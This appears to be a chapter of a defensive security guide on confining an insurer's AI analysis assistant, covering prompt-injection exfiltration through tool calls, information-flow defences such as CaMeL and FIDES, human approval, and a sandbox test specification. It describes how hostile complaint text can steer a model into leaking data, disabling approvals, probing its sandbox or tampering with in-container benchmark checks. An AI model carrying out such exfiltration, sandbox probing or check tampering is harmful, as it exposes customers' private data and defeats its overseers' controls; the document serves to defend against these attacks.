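Data moves slowly along this path because it has to pass through the model. The names of 2,000 customers, at 15 bytes each, become 40,000 characters in base64. If one address can hold 2,000 characters, the model would have to make 20 requests and copy every character correctly. A summary of a confidential document needs only one request. A stronger microVM would not affect either leak, and removing `run_python` would still leave the documents exposed.

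### Confinement, from 1973

The problem is much older than language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to stop a service, a program owned by someone other than the customer, from passing the customer's private data to the program's owner. He pointed out that such a leak generally leaves no sign, whereas a service that does its job badly leaves wrong answers as evidence.

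Lampson listed ways a service could leak a customer's data to the service's owner. It could store the data until the owner next called it, write to a file the owner could read, or send the owner a message. It could also encode data in the customer's bill, because the owner receives a copy. Restricting the form of the bill would reduce that leak to between a few bits and tens of bits. Lampson called a route covert if it was not intended to carry information at all, such as the service's effect on how busy the machine is.

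The simplest solution, which Lampson called total isolation, forbids the service to call any other program. He considered it impractical because even the operating system counts as another program. Under his alternative, which he called transitivity, any program that a confined program calls must also be confined, unless the customer trusts it not to leak the data or help with a leak.

Lampson's rule concerns programs that call each other directly, but it also makes sense when a program's output leads a model to make the call. The insurer's microVM confines the Python program, but the program's output goes to a model that is not confined. Once that model has read the hostile complaint, it is not trustworthy in Lampson's sense either. The rule would therefore require the insurer to confine the model, including every tool it can call. GitLab applied much the same reasoning to network allowlists,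 since allowing a service extends the sandbox's reach to whatever that service can reach.

Lampson also suggested masking, which keeps a useful channel open by letting the caller determine everything the confined program puts into it. For the bill, the customer would calculate the amount from published prices, and the service could accept or refuse the job. For `fetch_url`, the employee could type the address of an industry report herself before the model opens the complaints. The request would then contain no complaint data, although its timing could still reveal a little if the model decided when to send it.

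### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a different failure at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

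Hardy attributes the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler used its own permission to write the statistics and the user's permission to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which one the operating system should apply to each write. Having the compiler check the file name wouldn't have solved this, because the directory held other sensitive files and some requests to write there could be legitimate. Tymshare then let programs select either authority, but soon had applications that needed more than two.

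Hardy's preferred solution was capabilities, which smaller languages such as Starlark and Monty also use. The user would give the compiler a capability that both identifies the output file and permits writing to it. The user had no capability for the billing file, so they couldn't have passed one to the compiler.

The insurer's `search_files` could easily have the flaw that Hardy describes. If it runs under an account that can read every document, an employee in customer service can get personnel files through it, either by asking for them or because text in a complaint leads the model to request them. The tool should therefore search with her permissions. It would be safer still to give each session access only to the documents relevant to her question.

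Capabilities help less when the model legitimately needs two powers that are dangerous together. If it has access to both the complaints and the web, an injected instruction can cause it to use them together, and each use is authorised. Tymshare's compiler had only one user's request to carry out, whereas a language model can treat a stranger's text as a request. Willison explains the sequence that Rehberger calls the AI Kill Chain, in which a prompt injection turns the model into a confused deputy and the application then carries out its tool calls automatically.

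### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an assistant puts data at risk if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. He was writing mainly for people who connect tools from different suppliers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to models. A supplier can fix its own tool but can't protect users from a combination they assemble themselves, so Willison advises users to avoid combining all three capabilities.

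A few months later, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapted this test for developers. According to the rule, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval.

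The largest difference is that Meta's rule also covers actions that "change state", while the lethal trifecta concerns only data theft. Suppose the insurer adds a tool that closes complaints. A hostile complaint could then get the model to close all the others without sending any data to an outsider. Meta's rule covers this damage because the assistant would read strangers' text, have access to a sensitive system and change its contents.

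Meta's rule depends on what a developer considers sensitive. An automatic product suspension may involve no personal data, so a developer who associates property B with privacy could conclude that the agent has only A and C. Meta's example of this combination is an agent in a test environment, where an injection would have no meaningful effect. But an agent that posts on public websites also has A and C, and an attacker could use it to spread spam. Meta states that the rule does not address spam, the agent's own mistakes or misinformation in its answers, so the insurer's false count passes both tests.

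Both tests depend on identifying which properties an assistant has, and a developer can overlook one. For example, a developer might not realize that an assistant with only `run_python` can communicate externally through images in its answers, which the employee's browser loads. The tests can also be too strict, because an assistant may have all three properties without a path that connects them.

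Meta allows for this by letting an agent switch between permitted combinations during a session, as long as no attack can complete the whole chain. In its example, an agent uses the internet first, then permanently loses external communication before it opens internal systems. The insurer's assistant could likewise fetch industry figures, permanently disable `fetch_url` and only then open the complaints. A malicious web page could still distort the analysis, but it couldn't collect any complaints. Opening the complaints first would expose them, even with the same tools.

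The insurer's complaints file is both untrusted and private, so analyzing it involves properties A and B. Deleting the names would help somewhat, but the text would still contain people's descriptions of their accidents and illnesses. The insurer therefore has to limit C.

An analysis tool should start each new session with a new sandbox as well as a fresh context window. Meta's definition of a new session requires only the fresh context window, but a sandbox that persists can carry a file from one conversation to the next. The need for a new sandbox also follows from Lampson's first condition, that a confined program must keep nothing between calls.

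### When the program calls the tools

So far, every tool result has passed through the model, which uses a lot of tokens when there are many results. Suppose 600 complaints concern late payment and the employee asks how long those customers waited. If `search_files` returns one claim record at a time and each record takes 300 tokens, the model has to read 180,000 tokens to calculate a few averages. It might also need hundreds of turns to request the records.

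Anthropic's programmatic tool calling lets the program in the sandbox request the records itself. The developer marks which tools a program may call, and the program can call each one as a function. When it does, the program pauses while Anthropic's service passes the request to the developer's application. The application runs the tool and returns the result, and the program continues. The model receives only what the program prints at the end.

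Cloudflare's version, Code Mode, presents the tools as TypeScript functions because models are trained on far more ordinary code than tool calls. The model's code runs in a lightweight sandbox without general internet access and can reach the outside only through those functions. The tools' credentials stay outside the sandbox.

Both designs save tokens and time, and they avoid copying errors because the model doesn't have to retype data to move it between tools. If the program prints only the averages, any instructions in the claim records also stay out of the model's context.

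In ordinary tool calling, anything the program sends to another tool has to pass through the model. Calls from inside the code, however, go directly from the sandbox to the other tools. The microVM still protects the host, but the list of available functions now determines which data the program can obtain and where it can send it. If the list includes `fetch_url`, the program can quickly send out the whole complaints file, and the model has no chance to refuse a suspicious request.

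The tools run outside the sandbox, so the developer can still check each call, and should assume that an attacker chose the arguments. For the claims question, the insurer could replace the general search with a function that takes a claim number and returns two dates, and only for claims mentioned in the complaints file. It should also cap the number of calls and leave `fetch_url` off the list of tools the program can call. If the model can still call `fetch_url` itself, an attacker can still use the slower route through the program's printed output.

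### Fixing the plan before reading the data

Some defences let an assistant keep a risky set of tools but control how data moves between them. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, and Microsoft's FIDES both use Willison's Dual LLM pattern, which also keeps the summary hidden from the insurer's main model. In this pattern, the main model, or planner, chooses the tool calls, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted results. The planner handles those results only as named variables.

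CaMeL's planner writes the whole program from the user's request before any tool runs. For the insurer, it might write a program that uses the quarantined model to check whether each complaint concerns late payment, counts those that do and draws the chart. The hostile complaint can't add a web request to this program, because it is already complete when the quarantined model reads the complaint.

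The complaint can still affect the values the program handles. If the program sends a reply to an email address found in the complaint, whoever wrote the complaint can choose the recipient. CaMeL therefore also tracks where each value came from and applies security policies to tool calls.

CaMeL's planner has to write code for tool results before seeing them, so it needs good documentation. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that the standard tool descriptions in two benchmarks did not specify the structure of the results. An ordinary agent can work out the structure by looking at a result. The researchers added the missing descriptions and regard this as a modest, one-time job. That is reasonable for a fixed set of tools, but an uploaded spreadsheet often comes without documentation, and CaMeL's planner can't inspect it for surprises such as the insurer's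 mixed date formats.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested CaMeL against attacks that plant misleading data instead of instructions. In some of them, the attacker's text imitated the markers that separate pieces of data, so the quarantined model extracted the wrong value. Without a defence, 49.1% of attacks succeeded. CaMeL's two-model design alone reduced this to 25.0%, and adding data tracking with explicit policies reduced it to 23.1%.

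The strictest version stopped every attack because it also tracked implicit flows, in which data affects which action a program takes without being copied into that action. For example, a program might close a case only if the complaint mentions a refund. The instruction to close the case contains none of the customer's words, but those words still determined the outcome. The researchers warn that complete policies are much harder to write for real systems than for a test.

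### Labels that travel with the data

FIDES labels data by who may read it as well as by whether it is trusted. When a tool combines several sources, only people who may read all of them may read the result. If the claims and customer service departments may read the complaints, and claims and finance may read a payments file, the label for an analysis of both is

{claims, customer service} ∩ {claims, finance} = {claims}.

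Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against a policy. One basic policy permits a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced it. Another permits data to leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Either would stop the insurer's leak, because a stranger's complaint led to the web request and the owner of the web server isn't allowed to read the complaints. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lets a tool send data if the call satisfies either policy. An employee can then deliberately share a report with a new recipient, provided that no untrusted text influenced the request.

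FIDES is more flexible than CaMeL because its planner can open a variable and read it. Reading it marks the planner's context as untrusted, and from then on the policy blocks consequential actions. The insurer's model could therefore read the rows with odd dates and fix its program, but it could not call `fetch_url` for the rest of the session. This has much the same effect as Meta's one-way switch, except that the labels trigger it automatically.

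Labelling is harder when a sandbox persists between questions. A Python program may have read any file in its sandbox, so once the complaints are there, the labelling rule in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* marks all later results as untrusted and confidential, even a sum unrelated to the complaints. Using a fresh sandbox for each question avoids this.

Someone also has to assign the original labels. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* reports that GitHub's MCP server labels content from public code repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. This prevents an attack in which a stranger's message in a public repository makes an agent publish private code there. But the same rule would mislabel the insurer's complaints as trusted, because they are on a private server even though strangers wrote them. An integrity label should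 depend on who could have written the text, and a file's location is often a poor guide to that.

Labels also leave a small leak. FIDES controls which data goes into a tool call, but an outsider who can observe the calls may learn something from their order. If the assistant looks up one public page for complaints about injuries and another for complaints about theft, the pages' owner can infer what the complaints concern. FIDES deliberately doesn't block such leaks, because doing so would essentially forbid any call with publicly visible effects once the agent had used a tool that might read secret data.

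Developers can already use FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework, a library for building agents. GitHub's command-line coding agent has an experimental version that does not yet cover every tool.

### What these defences cost

FIDES was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. With GPT-4o, a basic agent carried out 152 injected tasks. Hiding untrusted data in variables reduced this to 21. Enforcing the security policies reduced it to zero for both FIDES and the basic agent, so the zero comes from the policies. FIDES completes more legitimate work under those policies than the basic agent does.

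The zero also depends on how the researchers set up and scored the test. They labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels could hardly miss an attack. They also excluded attacks that changed only the text of an answer and not the agent's actions, which would rule out the insurer's misleading summary.

The table gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed when nobody was attacking them.

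| Environment | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four environments, the policies cut the basic agent's completion rate from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised it to 50%. Some of the remaining failures were intended. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies forbid because prompt injections work the same way. Other failures were model errors, such as confusing variable names. With FIDES, OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-4o. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but they still can't complete tasks that the policies forbid.

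The loss depends heavily on whether the content of the data determines which tools the agent needs, as it did in about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks but only 5% of the office tasks. CaMeL and FIDES are suited to counting late-payment complaints, which takes the same steps whatever the complaints contain, but not to a request to read the complaints and follow up on anything unusual.

Simpler defences, such as classifiers that look for injected text, may interfere less with ordinary work. Willison is deeply suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in security. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an attacker that revises its text after seeing which attempts succeed. On a GPT-4o-mini agent, the classifier PIGuard blocked every fixed attack in the standard benchmark, but 28.0% of the revised attacks succeeded.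 Of the five defences that stopped almost all the fixed attacks, only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, also withstood the revised ones.

Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed much more often when users let the model choose an action based on the content instead of specifying one. "Deal with these complaints" is therefore a riskier request than "Count the complaints about late payment". The insurer can reduce its risk without spending money on software by encouraging staff to ask for specific results.

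### Asking a person first

Developers often rely on human approval for decisions the other defences can't settle, and with good reason, because some decisions depend on facts that no label contains. For example, an employee may know that a regulator who isn't on the list of permitted readers has requested a table of complaints. For this reason, Kolluri and colleagues let people decide whether to release confidential data. Meta asks for supervision, such as human approval, whenever an agent has all three properties.

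Microsoft argues that asking people to approve every consequential action scales poorly and makes them less vigilant. People also can't judge what an approval prompt doesn't show. Claude for Excel, for example, once left a spreadsheet formula out of its prompt. Injected text can also switch approval off, as in Rehberger's attacks on Amp and GitHub Copilot. Vendors are relying less on human approval, too. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* reports that in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, which checks actions automatically, the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans.

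Labels can reduce the number of approval requests, because only actions that would break a policy need approval. Kolluri and colleagues found that even basic labelling reduced approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering the completion rate. Their own agent, Prudentia, takes the labels and policies into account when planning, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES.

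They rightly point out that the usual way of reporting lost usefulness is unfair to systems like FIDES, because it compares an agent that may never ask for help with an undefended one that acts as if a person had approved everything. However, their own measurements come from sessions without attacks and assume that people approve every legitimate request. The results show how often an agent would interrupt someone, but not how often that person would catch an attack.

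Prudentia can also ask a person to approve data instead of actions. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can read it once and declare it trustworthy instead of approving each task separately. This works for a short email from a colleague, but it would be reckless for 2,000 complaints, because the employee would have to read all of them closely enough to notice the hostile one.

If the insurer wants to keep `fetch_url` available after the model has opened the complaints, the application should ask the employee before each request and show her the full address and which data influenced it. It should automatically reject addresses that contain long encoded strings, because she can't read them. She could sensibly approve a search for the opening hours of a repair garage that a customer mentions, because she can see that the address contains only the garage's name and town.

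## Specifying and testing an analysis sandbox

The limits on `run_python` depend on a Python image, a microVM, a storage system and the application that calls the insurer's other tools, and different people probably maintain each one. A one-page specification should list every limit, the component that enforces it, and a test that attempts to break it and must fail. Otherwise, a limit may stop working without anyone noticing.

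The specification below is for an insurer that runs its own microVMs and has 2,000 complaints to analyse. Each test is meant to fail, which means that the test program can't do what it attempts. A marker is a unique string that the tester puts in one place and looks for in others.

| | Rule | What enforces it | Test that must fail | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imports | Only pandas, NumPy, Matplotlib and the packages they need, at fixed versions | The read-only image, which the insurer builds before any complaint enters the sandbox | Load another package with Python's own import checks switched off | A permitted package contains a flaw or malicious code |
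| Kernel boundary | A new microVM for each question, on a patched host | Virtualization hardware, Firecracker and its jailer | Read a marker on the host or in another sandbox | An unknown flaw in Firecracker, KVM or the processor |
| Network | No network device | The host's settings for the microVM | Connect to the tester's server, or look up a name in the tester's domain | Data leaves through the output or another tool |
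| Files | Complaints read-only, one empty scratch folder, no shared host folders | The host, which attaches the disks | Change the complaints, or find a marker from an earlier question | The program can still read and misreport every complaint |
| Credentials | No role, keys or metadata service | The host and the application, which supply none | Find a test key that the application holds | Someone leaves a key in the image or an input file |
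| Time and memory | One processor, 2 GB of memory, 1 GB of scratch space, 60 seconds a run, six runs a question | The host, and the application for the number of runs | Exceed each limit, or keep a process running after the answer | An attacker wastes the permitted amount |
| Output | Whole numbers in a set range, fixed product names and one PNG chart, with errors reduced to a type and row number | A checker in the application | Return a sentence, a formula or an impossible count | A false count or misleading chart looks valid |
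| Neighbouring tools | `search_files` with the employee's permissions, and no `fetch_url` once the complaints are open | The application, which carries out every tool call | Send a marker from a complaint to the tester's server through any series of calls | The employee acts on a false answer or passes on a confidential one |

The specification doesn't limit the number of processes, because the host can't count them inside a microVM. A program that starts too many will exhaust only its own microVM's memory and processor.

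The insurer can't rely on the model to keep programs within the time and memory limits. Chua (2025), in *Running in CIRCLE?*, gave seven models from OpenAI and Google 1,260 prompts for programs that would use up processor time, memory or disk space. Refusal rates ranged from 0.5% to 7.1%. OpenAI's o4-mini, which refused most often, still carried out 70.2% of the requests. Some prompts describe work that an honest analyst might want, such as creating a million pandas data columns, so a refusal would not always be right, but a limit on the host works whatever the reason for the request.

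These limits also guard against accidents. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) describes a sandbox with a read-only system disk, no route to the internet, and two scratch areas of 8 GB and 2 GB. The researchers added the disk limits after the smallest model tested got into a loop and filled the disk.

### Limits that the code cannot reach

A program with administrator rights inside a sandbox can change any setting, stop any process and replace any file there, so it can remove any limit that depends on one of these.

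*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, by a developer who writes as georgebuilds, turns this idea into a scale. It is at version 1.0 and still awaiting community review. It divides a sandbox's defences into seven layers and scores each from 0 to 4 for how hard it is to bypass. The layers are separation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. The network examples below come from a longer guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*.

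| Strength | Meaning | Network example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Nothing limits the program | Full network access |
| 1, cooperative | The program can ignore or get around the limit | Proxy settings in environment variables |
| 2, software-enforced | A separate process enforces the limit, and only the operator can change it | A proxy that receives all traffic, whatever the program's settings |
| 3, kernel-enforced | The operating system enforces the limit, and nobody can weaken it during the session | A packet filter in the kernel |
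| 4, structural | The thing to protect, or the means of attack, does not exist inside the sandbox | No network device |

The guide adds that a limit that depends on the sandbox's boundary can't be stronger than that boundary, because a program that escapes the sandbox also escapes the limit. A limit enforced on the host or in a separate service can be stronger.

The insurer's microVM, separate disks, fixed memory and lack of a network device all score 4. gVisor would score 3 for separation from the host, and an ordinary container 2. The time limit scores 2. An import list in ordinary Python would score 1 because a program can get around it. The specification therefore relies on what the image contains. The taxonomy has no layer for output, but the insurer's checker fits the description of level 2.

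Scoring each type of protection separately makes uneven protection easy to see. E2B's sandboxes score 4 for separation from the host but 1 for credentials, because the program can read them from environment variables. According to georgebuilds, the most common setup combines a strong virtual machine with an open network and exposed credentials. georgebuilds gives no count to support this, but Amazon's default role for AgentCore shows how easily a strongly isolated sandbox can end up with credentials that have broad permissions.

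A score of 4 doesn't mean the enforcing component works correctly. The guide gives 4 to a proxy that keeps credentials outside the sandbox, and Docker Sandboxes had one. PCQuest reports that a change to a third-party agent kit could make this proxy send credentials to unapproved destinations without asking the developer again. The flaw affected 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub.

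The published scores also need checking. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, notes that the taxonomy covers 26 products but bases nearly all its scores on documentation rather than hands-on tests. It also points out that no layer covers what happens after containment fails, or how quickly an alert reaches a person. The insurer can fill that gap by giving a named person the authority and the means to switch off `run_python` immediately.

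### Observing a test from outside

When BeyondTrust tested Amazon's code interpreter, a command appeared to fail inside the sandbox even though its DNS lookup had already reached the researchers' server. Unit 42 also watched its own DNS server, and checked the sender's address to confirm that the query came from Amazon's network.

The insurer's tester should likewise watch the places where a forbidden action would leave a trace. Any traffic that gets out will appear in the logs of a test server or the DNS server for a test domain. On the host, the tester can see how much memory and processor time the microVM uses and whether it is still running after the answer. The application's log lists its tool calls. Each attempt needs a new marker so that the tester can match records to attempts.

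The tester should first run the network test in a sandbox with an open connection and confirm that the marker arrives in the log. If it doesn't, an empty log from the closed sandbox is not evidence that the sandbox blocked the connection.

Code under test can also falsify results collected inside the sandbox. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes this weakness in SWE-bench Verified, a test of models' programming skill. The benchmark runs a model's code and the program that checks it in the same container, where files the model has created can influence the check. The paper calls the boundary between the code and the checker "nominal, not enforced".

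Several tools test a sandbox from inside. ControlPlane's *sandbox-probe* reports which resources a program can reach, but to test a coding agent's sandbox, the tester has to ask the agent to run it. ControlPlane states that the tool doesn't yet protect against an agent that rewrites the report. The taxonomy's own probe, ast-probe, can give wrong results even without tampering. It may score a virtual machine with an ordinary kernel as having no isolation, and it can't detect monitoring on the host. Such probes are still useful for listing the files and settings that a program can read, which are harder to determine from outside.

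A customer of a hosted tool can monitor its own servers and storage logs but not the provider's host. LatticeFlow's *Execution Sandbox (Claude Managed Agent)* describes a check that an agent can't control its sandbox's limits. For Anthropic's cloud, the check relies on the company's guarantees. For self-hosted sandboxes, whose isolation it can't verify from outside, it reports an error. This is sensible because an unchecked limit shouldn't count as a pass.

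### What SandboxEval tried

*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) is a suite of 51 tests for systems that run code from language models. Nineteen tests gather information about the machine, its folders and its files. Another 17 try to change files or their permissions, eight try to communicate with outside systems, and seven try to cause damage, for example by filling the disk or shutting the machine down.

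The researchers wrote the tests by hand after trying to generate them with three small Code Llama models. Even after the explanations mixed into the models' programs were removed, only about 40% were valid Python, and most of those still needed repairs before they would run. Current models write much better code, so a developer could probably use them to extend the suite.

Rabin and colleagues ran the suite on Dyff, their institute's open-source platform for assessing AI systems. Dyff runs untrusted code in gVisor under an ordinary user account, with time and resource limits and a read-only copy of the data. Its network policy blocks everything except a few internal addresses. Dyff denied all eight attempts to communicate with the outside and all seven damaging operations.

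On a research laptop, every attempt at outside communication succeeded, and so did the attempts to restart the machine or shut it down. The laptop results make Dyff's results more convincing because they show that the communication tests can detect an open network.

The most useful finding was that code in Dyff could read environment variables that included keys, network addresses and hashes, a mistake the damage tests would have missed. This led the team to review whether the container needed those variables. The code could write only to `/tmp`, which holds temporary files, and `/proc`, where Linux presents information about running processes. The team then checked that neither offered a way to alter the host.

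Dyff also let code read details of its processor, network and operating system. Rabin and colleagues thought these details offered little help with an escape, but they can still reveal secrets. In the AI Security Institute's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to learn what it could about its sandbox. It identified the institute from names in the network configuration and certificates, and worked out an employee's full name from a username in the DNS settings. The researchers hid some of these details, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover them. The insurer's tester should therefore search the image for staff names and internal addresses as well as keys.

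SandboxEval determines most results from inside the sandbox. It records "denied" if a test program gets a permission error or doesn't get the expected result, so a lookup that left the sandbox but received no answer would count as denied. The suite would probably still have detected Amazon's leak, because one of its tests makes a lookup and lookups from Amazon's sandbox did return answers.

To avoid harming a badly configured system, the researchers also replaced dangerous actions with safer checks. For example, instead of filling the disk, they checked whether a program could write random data to various folders. They acknowledge that such checks don't guarantee what the real action would do. The insurer can get firmer evidence by filling the disk and memory of a sandbox on a spare machine while someone watches the host.

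Rabin and colleagues also cite earlier research that found files from one session in OpenAI's sandbox could be read in another. SandboxEval has no test that compares two sessions, so the insurer's specification includes one in its files row.

### What a pass leaves open

A test suite can try only the attacks its developers have thought of. A machine with the Linux flaw that Yibelo used against Firecracker in October 2026 could have passed every test in the specification the day before he disclosed it. SandboxEscapeBench doesn't fill this gap, because every escape in the original study relied on a known flaw or configuration mistake, according to Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026).

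A pass also applies only to the settings the tester used. Aident's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation* gives the example of Google's Agent Sandbox for Kubernetes, which blocks private networks and the metadata service by default but allows connections to the public internet. If a team tests a locked-down copy and then deploys the default, the test results don't apply to the deployed sandbox.

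Even the right setting may not do what its name suggests. *Anthropic исправила проблему обхода песочницы в Claude Code* (Хакер, 2026) reports that a flaw in Claude Code's sandbox caused a setting meant to block all outgoing traffic to allow all of it. Aonan Guan, the researcher who described the flaw, pointed out that a user without a sandbox at least knows there is no protection.

Testing `run_python` alone reveals nothing about the tools around it. The taxonomy counts data theft as addressed if a product's file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. The insurer's sandbox easily meets that standard, but the complaints could still leak through `fetch_url`. The test in the last row of the specification therefore has to cover the whole assistant, including every path to an outsider on the insurer's diagram.

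For that test, the tester should make the tool calls directly, as if an attacker already controlled the model. If the test relies on the model following a planted instruction, the attack may fail only because the model refused that time, but the application's rule has to hold even when the model complies.

The insurer should repeat the tests whenever it changes the image, the host's software, the sandbox's settings, a role or the list of tools. Much of this testing can be automated. claude-sandbox's *Verification checks* describes a command that runs 18 pass-or-fail checks and, if all pass, ten attempts to break out. Any failure makes the command report an error, which can stop a new version from being released.

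Scheduled tests are also necessary, perhaps monthly, because a provider can change a service without the customer doing anything. Amazon did this when it rolled back its first fix for the lookup leak. According to Хакер, Anthropic fixed another flaw in Claude Code's network filter in March 2026 without notifying users, about five and a half months after the sandbox's release. Regular tests won't find every such flaw, but they can catch a limit that has stopped working.

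### A lighter specification for public data

Suppose the insurer also lets visitors to its website ask questions about published road accident statistics. This tool has no neighbours and holds no private data, so some rules can be looser. But strangers can ask for programs directly, so the rules that protect the machine matter at least as much as before.

| | Lighter rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
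| Imports | A wide choice of preinstalled packages | A malicious package has no private data to steal and no connection |
| Kernel boundary | No change | Public data does not protect the host or other users |
| Network | No change | Preinstalled packages and a copied file make a connection unnecessary, and an attacker could use one against others |
| Files | Data can stay loaded between one visitor's questions | Tampering affects only that visitor's results |
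| Credentials | No change | A key could open more than the public data |
| Time and memory | No change for each run, plus a limit on runs per visitor | Anyone can start a program |
| Output | The model can read free text and full error messages, but the screen still shows only inert content | No other tool can act on an injected instruction |
| Neighbouring tools | None | A new tool could act on the output, so adding one requires a new specification |

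The looser output rule makes the biggest practical difference because it lets the model look at the rows that caused an error, fix its program, and describe patterns in the data in its own words. The answer may still be wrong if someone has tampered with the published file, so the insurer should download it from the official source and check any figure it plans to use in setting prices.

The kernel boundary is the most demanding rule to meet. The taxonomy's guide recommends strength 4 for untrusted code and accepts 2 or 3 for an organisation's own reviewed code. Nobody reviews a program that a visitor has just requested, so this tool needs a microVM even though its data is public.

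If the insurer later lets visitors upload their own files, the stricter rules for files and output should apply again, because those files may contain private records and text from strangers.
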